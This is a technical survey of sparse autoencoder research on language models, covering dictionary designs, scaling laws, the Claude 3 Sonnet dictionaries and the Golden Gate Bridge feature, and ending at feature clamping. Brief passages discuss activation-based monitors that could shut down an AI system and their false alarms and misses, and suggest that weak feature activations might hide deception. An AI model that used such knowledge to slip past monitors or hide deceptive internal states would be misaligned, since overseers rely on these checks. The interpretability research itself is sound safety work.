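Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced this kind of autoencoder in 2013. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Its main convenience is that researchers can set L0 directly, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to try several values of $\lambda$ and measure the resulting L0.

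With 32,768 features on GPT-2 Small, TopK reconstructed activations better than an L1 SAE at the same L0 and about as well as a gated SAE. The advantage over L1 grew with the size of the dictionary. To check for shrinkage, the researchers froze the dictionary and the choice of active features, then searched for the feature strengths that best reconstructed each activation. These were higher on average than the SAE's own strengths in L1 SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs.

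TopK needs a partial sort to find the largest feature activations on each token. It also overfits to the $k$ used in training, so reconstruction gets worse if someone later keeps many more than $k$ features. Gao and colleagues could prevent this by adding a second reconstruction error, computed with $4k$ features and given one eighth of the weight, though this slightly reduced accuracy at $k$.

A more basic limitation of TopK SAEs is that every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or a technical term. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $nk$ largest feature activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number of features can vary by token, with an average of $k$.

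In an example with two tokens and $k = 2$, the first token has readings of 5, 4 and 3, and the second has readings of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps two readings on each token, so it discards the 3 and keeps the 0.5. BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings across both tokens, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1. If the directions are at right angles and the readings are accurate, BatchTopK reduces the total squared error from 9.04 to 0.29 with the same number of active features.

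After training, BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold so that a token's features don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. The trained SAE is then a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all features.

Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active features in their BatchTopK SAEs varied from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU in every respect on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU, but the language model predicted text better with the JumpReLU reconstructions, except at the lowest L0 of 16. These SAEs were trained on only a billion tokens each, an eighth as many as those in *Jumping Ahead*, and the study did not test interpretability. I would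 not rank BatchTopK and JumpReLU on this evidence.

### Nested dictionaries

These designs all change how an SAE chooses active features and measures their strengths, but not what kind of feature a large dictionary contains. As a dictionary grows, training can lower the loss by replacing broad features with many narrow ones. It can also lower the loss by leaving gaps in a broad feature and filling them with narrower ones, which researchers call absorption.

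*Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep the broad features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes choosing several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where the last is the full dictionary, and training the SAE to reconstruct the activation at every size:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big\lVert x - c - \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2.$$

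If the sizes are 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000, for example, the first 2,000 features are used in all three reconstructions and the last 24,000 only in the largest. The first 2,000 must therefore reconstruct the activations reasonably well without the later features. The sizes can stay fixed or change at random from batch to batch.

The design doesn't change the forward pass of a trained SAE, and it works with any method of choosing active features. For example, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combines it with BatchTopK. Training has to compute several reconstructions instead of one and compromise between them, so the full dictionary should reconstruct a little worse than one trained only on the full reconstruction.

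### Reviving dead features

Larger dictionaries tend to have more dead features. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they did nothing to prevent it. Bricken and colleagues had periodically reset dead features, but Gao and colleagues used two gentler methods that work well together.

Each feature's encoder vector starts out parallel to its decoder direction, so at first the feature detects the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. The two vectors can diverge during training.

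The second method gives dead features a task of their own. The SAE counts a feature as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. On each token, it takes the 512 dead features with the highest readings and uses them to reconstruct the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the living features left behind. The loss gains the term

$$\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{e}$ is this reconstruction of the error. Dead features now receive a gradient, which pulls them towards whatever the SAE is still missing. The term adds about 10% to the cost of training. BatchTopK uses it too, while JumpReLU SAEs had few dead features without it.

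### Sixteen million features on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues used these methods to train a TopK dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of the features were dead. The activations came from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. Training used 40 billion tokens, in passages of 64 tokens each.

The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, which uses a model with its residual stream set to zero as the baseline. That model predicts so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The researchers therefore estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does when running on the reconstruction, and found it was about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. I find this number more informative, and it means that the reconstruction lost much of what GPT-4 had learned.

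A larger dictionary would help, but slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of fully trained dictionaries on GPT-4 as a function of the number of features and $k$. With 32 active features, the formula gives a normalised squared error of about 0.42 for 131,000 features and 0.30 for 16.8 million. However many features are added, it never falls below about 0.20. The researchers don't fully understand this floor, but suggest that part of each activation may have little or no structure. Training must also grow with the dictionary, and ten times as many features took about 4.5 times as many tokens. The 16-million dictionary itself stopped short of full training because computing power ran out. (Anthropic fitted similar laws before choosing its settings for Claude 3 Sonnet.)

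### Public dictionaries

Outsiders cannot run GPT-4 themselves, so most researchers use dictionaries for open models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) was the first large collection, and Gemma Scope 2 followed for the next generation of Gemma models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare these and two other collections with their own:

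| Collection | Language models | Places in each layer | Features per dictionary | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16K, 64K, 128K, 256K | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 32K, 128K | TopK |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16K, 64K, 128K, 256K | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | 32K, 64K, 80K | TopK |
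| He and colleagues | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16K, 65K | JumpReLU |

The comparison simplifies by listing every collection as covering every layer, at least for the last one. For Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues trained dictionaries at all three places in every layer, with both sizes and with target L0s of 80 and 160. Qwen3-4B has only the smaller size, at an L0 of 80. For Qwen3-8B, the collection covers only the residual stream of the first nine layers, with 65K features and an L0 of 160. The millions of features in the paper's title are the total across many dictionaries, each far smaller than OpenAI's.

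Raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed how much of the activations' variance these dictionaries explained, but it generally let the language model predict text better. Larger dictionaries weren't always better. On attention outputs, the 65K dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than the 16K ones.

### Does better reconstruction give better features?

Nearly every gain reported so far is in reconstruction at a given L0. Gao and colleagues explain that this cannot be the final goal, because a dictionary with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature. We would learn nothing from such a dictionary, even though it would reconstruct perfectly with one active feature per token.

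SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, therefore adds tests closer to what people want from features. *Sparse probing* checks whether a handful of features can identify a labelled concept. *Targeted concept removal* switches off the features tied to one concept and checks whether a classifier for that concept fails while classifiers for other concepts keep working. A third test starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut, such as judging a person's profession by gender, and measures whether removing a few features makes it rely on the right information.

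Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably bring better scores on such tests, according to Barez and colleagues, and the ranking of designs depended on the test. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, deliberately give up some reconstruction accuracy in training. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they tend to be best or close to best on all three tests, and that their scores hold steady or improve as the dictionary grows, but that nesting does not make separate training runs find the same features.

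Gao and colleagues had found a similar conflict between measures on GPT-2 Small. More active features made it easier, up to a point, to find one that matched a known concept, but made features harder to describe with simple token patterns. Small differences between designs may also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues note that two runs of the same design with different random seeds can differ more than two designs do, and that few comparisons have checked for this.

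### Designs in use in 2026

No design has replaced the others. Barez and colleagues find that JumpReLU and TopK are the most common for language models with one to ten billion parameters. They recommend TopK when computing power is limited, because it doesn't require tuning a penalty, and JumpReLU when there is time for tuning. That difference has narrowed, because JumpReLU SAEs can also be trained towards a target L0, as He and colleagues did. BatchTopK is also in regular use, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for all its SAEs.

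## Training dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet predate most of these designs. Templeton and colleagues published the results on Anthropic's website on 21 May 2024, and the paper reached the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. Before the 2024 publication, a major worry was that dictionary learning would not scale to a model people used.

Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The researchers studied the version customers were using, which had been fine-tuned for chat. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, so outsiders can't tell how many features the dictionaries have for each dimension of the activations.

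### Activations from the middle layer

The researchers trained the SAEs on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer entries than an MLP layer has neurons, so an SAE needs fewer weights and less compute. They also expected the middle of the model to contain interesting abstract features.

Their other reason was *cross-layer superposition*. Training doesn't force a model to keep each factor in a single layer, so several MLP layers may each contribute part of it. A dictionary for one layer would capture only that layer's part. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so by the midpoint it already combines their contributions to a factor. This doesn't help with factors that later layers complete, and Templeton and colleagues did not know how to solve that.

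The training data was text similar to part of Claude's pretraining data. It contained no images and no transcripts formatted as chats with Claude. Some features respond to images and chats anyway. But the SAEs had no examples of anything the model represents only in chats, so these dictionaries may be weakest on the conversations people use the model for.

### Three dictionary sizes

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, all with an L1 coefficient $\lambda$ of 5:

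| Features | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |

In each dictionary, an average token activated fewer than 300 features, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, an average token activated fewer than one in 39,000 live features.

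Dead features wasted much of the largest dictionary. It had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about 4.3 times as many live ones. Anthropic's training recipe had worked well on smaller dictionaries, leaving under 1% of features dead, but it failed at this size. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million features, half as many as Anthropic's largest, and ended up with more live ones because only 7% were dead.

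The researchers counted a feature as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of these features may just be rare, since a feature active on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of not appearing in such a sample.

In January 2025, Anthropic described a new recipe with two measures against dead features. It sets the initial offsets so that about 10,000 features are active on each activation when training begins. It also adds a small penalty for inactive features, which grows as a feature's reading falls further below its threshold. This penalty gives inactive features a gradient that pushes their readings back up.

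### Scaling laws

Before the larger training runs, the team tuned its methods using *scaling laws*, which are formulas fitted to many small runs to predict how results change with size.

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. The researchers used each activation only once, so the number of steps also determined the amount of data. With a fixed compute budget, training a larger dictionary means training it for fewer steps. If the dictionary is too large, its features get too little training, and if it is too small, extra steps hardly help. The researchers tried many combinations and recorded which gave the lowest loss at each budget.

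The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by ten always reduced the loss by about the same proportion. The best number of features $m$ and the best number of steps $s$ also followed power laws in the compute $C$:

$$m \propto C^{a}, \qquad s \propto C^{1-a}.$$

The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to $m$ times $s$. The number of features grew somewhat faster than the number of steps, so $a$ is above ½. If $a$ were 0.6, 100 times as much compute would allow about 16 times as many features and 6 times as many steps.

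These runs all used the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The researchers then tuned the rate at several compute budgets, found that the best rate fell as the budget grew, and extrapolated the trend to the large runs. They also used the scaling laws to choose the number of training steps for the dictionary of 34 million features.

Training minimises the loss, which is only a proxy for interpretability. Templeton and colleagues relied on it because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features and fewer dead ones, but they had little confidence that it was the best measure. In one experiment, they replaced the L1 penalty with one that levels off for strong features. The usual measures improved, but the features became less interpretable, and they didn't know why.

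Anthropic chose $\lambda$ by checking which values gave the most useful features, because losses computed with different values aren't comparable. In the same April 2024 update, its researchers warned that the link between low loss and useful features might no longer hold at a large enough scale.

Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" to choose a dictionary's size by the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. A larger dictionary can reach a low error more easily because it has more directions to choose from, and they give unlimited features as the extreme case. They prefer to train for longer than this method would require, though not to convergence. Their objection is strong, because minimising loss for a fixed amount of compute usually means stopping while the features are still improving.

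They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. Scaling laws from a small model would therefore be too optimistic for a large one.

### The London borough test

Templeton and colleagues also measured how many known concepts had a feature. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the phrase's last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each feature based on text where it was active. A person then judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. A description mentioning mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman did not count, but one that said "especially Richard Feynman" barely did.

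Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many areas. But the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in their largest dictionary.

The 60% figure is rough. The test would miss a feature that ranked sixth on the chosen phrase or had a poor description, but it counted a feature for only part of a concept as a success.

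Coverage improved with dictionary size, but such improvements can be due to chance, because a larger dictionary has more features that might happen to match a concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored how well features matched labelled concepts in images, and the scores rose with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs. Templeton and colleagues reduced the risk of chance matches by considering only five features per concept and having a person check the descriptions.

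### The frequency threshold

Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in text. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. The counts contain some errors because some names have other meanings, such as "lead", which is also a verb.

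Common elements almost always had a feature, while elements that the text rarely or never mentioned did not. The same pattern held in the other categories. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}.$$

In the largest dictionary, which has about 12 million live features, a concept has a 50% chance of having its own feature if it appears slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. In the smallest, that threshold is slightly less than once in a million tokens. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live features, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a feature roughly coincided for the three dictionaries.

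A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is over 80 times rarer than the largest dictionary's threshold. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features before we could expect one to represent that concept. If 65% of its features were still dead, it would need about 2.9 billion in total.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) explain in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* why SAEs should learn common factors first. In their simplest model, each factor is either absent or present at strength 1. A factor without a feature adds a squared error of 1 whenever it is present. A factor with its own feature adds only the penalty $\lambda$, which is below 1 in this model because the activations are on a smaller scale. Giving a feature to a factor with frequency $p$ therefore lowers the average loss by

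$$p(1-\lambda).$$

The more common the factor, the larger this gain. The best dictionary with $N$ features thus covers the $N$ most common factors.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the threshold may also reflect Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one. The rarest factor in a dictionary of $N$ features would then have a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

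The rule may not hold for much larger dictionaries. Some factors may vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by dividing the circle among more features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most common factor behaved this way, and a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million factors. They could not determine whether this happens in real models. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic.

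It is also unclear whether a missing feature means that the SAE had too few examples of the concept or that Claude 3 Sonnet never learned a distinct direction for it. The SAE and the model learned from similar text, so a concept that was rare for one was rare for both.

The reconstruction can contain a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, which together identify New York City when both are active. Some of the missing London boroughs may have similar combinations. The borough test counts only concepts with a dedicated feature, so it may understate how many the dictionary carries information about. But someone who wants to detect or steer a concept with a single feature would still need a dedicated one.

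### The cost of a complete dictionary

Learning rare features takes more data as well as larger dictionaries. If training needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would then take over 80 times as much data. Compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so it would rise about 7,000-fold for one layer.

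*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tested how much of the training data has to be distinct. It trained SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for a fixed number of steps while varying the number of distinct activations. With the largest budget, 1.28 billion training tokens, reconstruction stopped improving noticeably at about 20 million distinct activations for 16,000 features and about 160 million for 128,000. Both are roughly 1,200 activations per feature, which fits the assumption that data must grow with the dictionary.

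Reusing activations beyond that point worked almost as well as collecting new ones, and it reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64. These savings may not extend to rare concepts, because reconstruction error depends mostly on common factors, and an SAE cannot learn a factor that never occurs in its data, however often the data is reused. The dictionaries were also hundreds of times smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

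Templeton and colleagues thought they were far from finding all the features in the middle layer, and quite likely short by orders of magnitude. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic wrote in its public summary that the compute needed would "vastly exceed" the amount used in training.

This is an informed guess, because the researchers had no estimate of how many features exist and weren't sure that "all the features" was the right way to think about it. Even one dictionary is a very large network. If the residual stream had 4,096 dimensions, a common size, an SAE with 34 million features would have about 275 billion weights.

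The researchers concluded that the field needed much more efficient methods. Their suggestions included a *mixture of experts*, a network divided into parts, only a few of which run on each input. They also suggested using gradients, which measure how changes in an activation affect the model's output, to learn rare features from less data. Anthropic had briefly tried a version of this on a one-layer transformer, and the features seemed about as good as ordinary ones. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses specialised SAEs meant to capture the rare concepts of a particular domain.

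## What the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to

Anthropic identifies the Golden Gate Bridge feature as 34M/31164353, meaning feature number 31,164,353 in the dictionary of 34 million features. Researchers named the feature after looking at its strongest activations, so the name is a hypothesis about what it responds to. The feature might also be active on text unrelated to the bridge, or inactive on text about it.

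### Text, other languages and pictures

Templeton and colleagues ran Claude 3 Sonnet on text from the Pile and from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and collected the passages on which each feature was most active. They published five of the top 20 passages for the bridge feature, and all five name the bridge. One compares another structure to it, one mentions the park next to it, and one describes hurrying to see it before sunset.

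A feature that only detected the words "Golden Gate Bridge" could have the same top examples. The researchers therefore took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several other languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The feature was still strongly active on each sentence, and its average activation over the sentence's tokens was higher than that of any other feature in the dictionary. The Chinese name, 金門大橋, shares no letters with the English one, so the feature can't depend on spelling.

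The first sentences of encyclopedia articles about the bridge are an easy case, because their purpose is to identify it. But several of these sentences also mention San Francisco and the strait the bridge crosses, and the features for such places were less active on average than the bridge feature.

The response to pictures is more surprising, because the SAE's training data contained no images. The researchers gave the model an image of the bridge and ignored any feature that was also active on an image of Taylor Swift, because some features are active on almost every picture. The bridge feature was the most active of those that remained. Two features for places in San Francisco and for the city's phone numbers came next, followed by one for landmarks and nature trails.

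The SAE was trained only on text, so it could not have learned to associate a picture of the bridge with its name. Claude 3 Sonnet's own activations for the two must therefore point partly in the same direction. This is good evidence that the feature reflects something in the model and not just a pattern in the SAE's training text. The example images are little evidence of how reliably the feature responds to images, though, because the researchers picked them by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons.

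### Other features for the bridge, and nearby directions

Several features are active on the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The second most active responds to the word "bridge" in multiple languages, and the third to words in phrases involving "Golden Gate". The fourth responds to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, such as the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke", and the fifth to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. The SAE thus represents this token partly by the specific landmark and partly by more general properties that the landmark shares with other bridges and tourist sights.

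The dictionary of one million features contains some broader features that overlap with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. One responds to monuments and popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Another responds to transit infrastructure, including bridges, trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

Templeton and colleagues also used cosine similarity to find features with directions close to the bridge feature's. Among the nearest were features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, which is near the city, were less similar. Those for tourist regions elsewhere, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were less similar still. Anthropic's public summary also lists as neighbours the Golden State Warriors basketball team,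 California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco.

Features that are close in direction tend to be related in meaning, at least in this neighbourhood. The evidence is informal, since people judged whether the features were related by reading their labels. The neighbourhood also contains a San Francisco feature that splits into narrower ones in the larger dictionaries.

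The bridge feature may also respond to some related subjects because their features have similar directions to its own. Suppose the Alcatraz feature is active at strength 10, and its direction has a dot product of 0.3 with the vector the encoder uses to detect the bridge. This adds 3 to the bridge feature's input. Unless the encoder's offset is negative enough to cancel this, the bridge feature becomes weakly active on a passage about Alcatraz.

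### How specific the feature is

*Specificity*, as Templeton and colleagues use the word, is the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the feature is active when the concept is present:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept}).$$

Elsewhere in machine learning, these are usually called precision and recall.

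For the Arabic and DNA features of the earlier one-layer model, researchers could measure specificity by checking the characters in the text. No such check exists for a reference to a bridge, which may not use its name. Templeton and colleagues instead asked Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, to score about 1,000 activations of the feature, drawn from the SAE's training data. It used this scale:

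| Score | Relation between the feature's description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to a part of the passage far from the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The researchers also checked some of the scores by hand. They ran the same test on three other features, which respond to monuments, transit and brain sciences. They chose all four features because their meanings seemed straightforward, so the results don't show how specific a typical feature is.

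The bridge feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, and Claude 3 Opus rated them highly consistent with the feature's name. Its ratings fell as the activations got weaker. The feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The transit feature behaved similarly, and some of its weak activations were on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

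Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for this decline. The feature's strength may reflect how confident the model is that the bridge is relevant, or how central an example the text is. The SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring features cleanly, or interference between overlapping directions may affect the model itself. The feature's name may also be slightly wrong, with the error visible only when the feature is weakly active.

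If weak activations are errors, we can discard them and keep the feature's name, but if they carry information about related landmarks, the name is too narrow. The researchers expected very weak activations not to mean much. They had seen that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs have such a threshold built in, but the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet don't.

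### Naming a feature after its strongest examples

Robert Huben, who worked on the 2023 study by Cunningham and colleagues, objected to the feature's name two weeks after *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out. In a LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (Huben, 2024), he compared naming the feature after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". He accepted that very strong activations correspond to the bridge. But most activations are weak, and he wrote that the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge by the paper's own scale. He estimated by eye from the published graph that under 10% of activations are strong enough to justify the name.

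He also thought that the presentation made the problem easy to miss. Anthropic's feature browser shows examples from evenly spaced ranges of activation strength, so a range that contains a tiny fraction of the activations looks as important as one that contains most of them. The best-known experiment clamps the feature at ten times its maximum, so it doesn't test what the feature does at a tenth of its maximum.

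A feature's activity can be strong evidence of a reference to the bridge even if most of its activations are unrelated, because such references are so rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one token in a million refers to the bridge, and that a feature is active on every such token and on ten others per million. Only one in eleven of its activations is then about the bridge. Yet the feature is inactive on 99.999% of unrelated tokens, and a token that activates it is about 90,000 times more likely than a random token to refer to the bridge. The same arithmetic applies to any feature for a rare concept.

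However, it doesn't help someone who wants to act on an activation. Huben's example is a monitor that shuts down an AI system when a feature for code errors is active too often. If most activations have nothing to do with code errors, the monitor will raise too many false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces these but makes the monitor miss some real errors. I think he is right that the name is accurate only when the activation is strong.

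### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, so it is encouraging that these are the ones specific to the feature's concept.

Because of how the decoder works, removing a strong activation changes the residual stream more than removing a weak one. Suppose a feature has 1,000 activations, 900 at 10% of its maximum and 100 at 70%. The strong ones are a tenth of the activations but make up 44% of the total strength. A commenter on Huben's post suggested weighting activations by strength in this way instead of counting them equally.

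The same commenter pointed out that removing weak activations still makes the language model's predictions worse, though by less. Later parts of the model may depend on them. If a later feature combines the bridge feature with one for positive sentiment, someone who understands only strong bridge activations can't explain what the later feature does when both inputs are weak. Weak activations of several features with harmless names might even represent something important, such as deception.

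Huben replied that it might be best to ignore any activation below about half of a feature's maximum. But he also wanted to know how many tokens activate any feature above that level. If few do, names based on strong activations don't describe most of the model's processing.

A later experiment on Gemma 2 2B partly supports both sides. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared removing features that respond to a single token with removing other features of similar strength at the same positions. Removing the single-token features changed the model's output scores more. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the single-token feature always had the larger effect, the effect size was 0.27 to 0.43 in the weakest quarter of activations and 0.69 to 0.83 in the strongest. So what a feature responds to matters even at low strength, but it matters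 more at high strength. The bridge feature is not tied to a single token, so its weak activations may behave differently.

### How sensitive the feature is

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the announcement of the public demonstration, describes a combination of neurons that "activates when it encounters a mention (or a picture)" of the bridge. Read strictly, this is a claim about sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues had not been able to measure rigorously. The top examples can't test it, because the researchers found them by looking for text where the feature was active. The Wikipedia sentences and the pictures do test it, but there were only a few.

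A fair sample of text about a concept is hard to get. A person or language model writing test passages may leave out many of the ways the concept normally comes up. A feature may also represent something narrower than its name suggests, in which case it will be inactive on much of the text that fits the name.

Huben proposed searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how active the feature is on it. The next month, Anthropic ran a broader test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and rated how relevant a concept was to each one from 0 to 10. The researchers then checked whether the feature was active anywhere in the snippets rated at least 9.

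Even these 20 million tokens contained too few passages about the bridge to test its feature. An exact search takes much less compute than having a language model rate every snippet, so it could have covered far more text.

The other three features were inactive on most of the highly relevant snippets, even though a single active token would have counted as a success. The monuments feature, for example, was inactive on a snippet rated 9 that described Angkor Wat, a temple complex in Cambodia. The transit feature was inactive on a discussion of city traffic and tunnel-boring machines. Each of the three was still among the most sensitive 10% or so of features for its concept, but some other features did much better. A feature for the history of tourist attractions was active on every snippet that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rated 9 or above for monuments and tourist destinations.

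Anthropic's researchers suggested that several features may together represent a broad topic. Where the brain sciences feature was inactive, they often found other features that seemed relevant, including one that tends to be active near the word "brain". But they couldn't explain every clear instance of a concept this way, and they warned that the dictionaries might be missing part of Claude 3 Sonnet's knowledge.

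The bridge feature may well do better, because a single landmark is a much narrower concept than transit or neuroscience. A test on open models by Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gives some reason for optimism. Without using names, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a feature was active, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the features they tested scored well. Of 1,347 that were highly interpretable by an automated score, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

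The failures appear to be real. Human raters judged 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The raters did not know where each passage came from.

But Tian and colleagues could test only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and stayed active when the surrounding text was shortened. At the largest dictionary size, this excluded 79% of the features, and a feature for something as rare as the bridge might not have qualified. They also counted any activation above zero as a success. Raising the threshold enough to make the bridge feature specific could only lower its sensitivity or leave it unchanged.

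Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. ReLU SAEs were among the least sensitive designs. The bridge feature comes from a ReLU dictionary with about 12 million live features. If the trend continues to that size, the other features in that dictionary may be even less sensitive.

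## Steering with a feature and the Golden Gate Claude demonstration

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the bridge feature affects what Claude 3 Sonnet writes, which we can't learn just from knowing what activates it. They set the feature's strength themselves and looked at how the model's answers changed. They call this *feature steering*, and they do it by *clamping* the feature, which means holding it at a chosen strength while the model runs.

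### How clamping works

The model processes text as usual up to the middle layer. There, the following happens on every token:

1. The SAE encodes the activation $x$ as feature strengths and rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$. The difference, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error.
2. The researchers replace the strength $f$ of one feature with a fixed value $c$ and leave all the other strengths alone.
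3. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the changed list of strengths, and the researchers add the old error $e$ back.
4. The later layers run on the result, $x'$.

If $d$ is the feature's direction, with length 1, the change in step 2 turns the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ into $\hat{x} + (c-f)\,d$. Adding the error gives

$$x' = \hat{x} + (c-f)\,d + e = x + (c-f)\,d.$$

The rest of the dictionary cancels out, so clamping simply moves the activation along one direction.

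Keeping the error ensures that setting $c$ equal to $f$ changes nothing. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet leave up to 35% of the activations' variance unexplained, so without the error, the model would behave differently even if nobody had changed a feature.

Suppose, with made-up values, that the feature's strength $f$ is 0.3 on some token and that its highest observed strength is 8. Clamping the feature at ten times the maximum means $c = 80$, so the researchers add $79.7d$ to the activation. On a token that already refers to the bridge, with $f = 8$, they add $72d$. A simpler method, *addition*, adds the same multiple of $d$ to the activation at every token. For a rare feature the two methods are nearly the same, since $f$ is zero on almost every token.

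In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this change's length of 79.7 exceeds the average activation length, which is about 64 under Anthropic's scaling. The change can also activate other features whose directions overlap with $d$. If another feature's encoder vector has a dot product of only 0.1 with $d$, the change raises that feature's reading by about 8, as much as the bridge feature's observed maximum.

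Templeton and colleagues clamp the feature on both the user's question and the model's answer. Because the model generates each new token from the text so far, a mention of the bridge makes further mentions more likely, in addition to the effect of clamping.

### From ten times the maximum to a hundred

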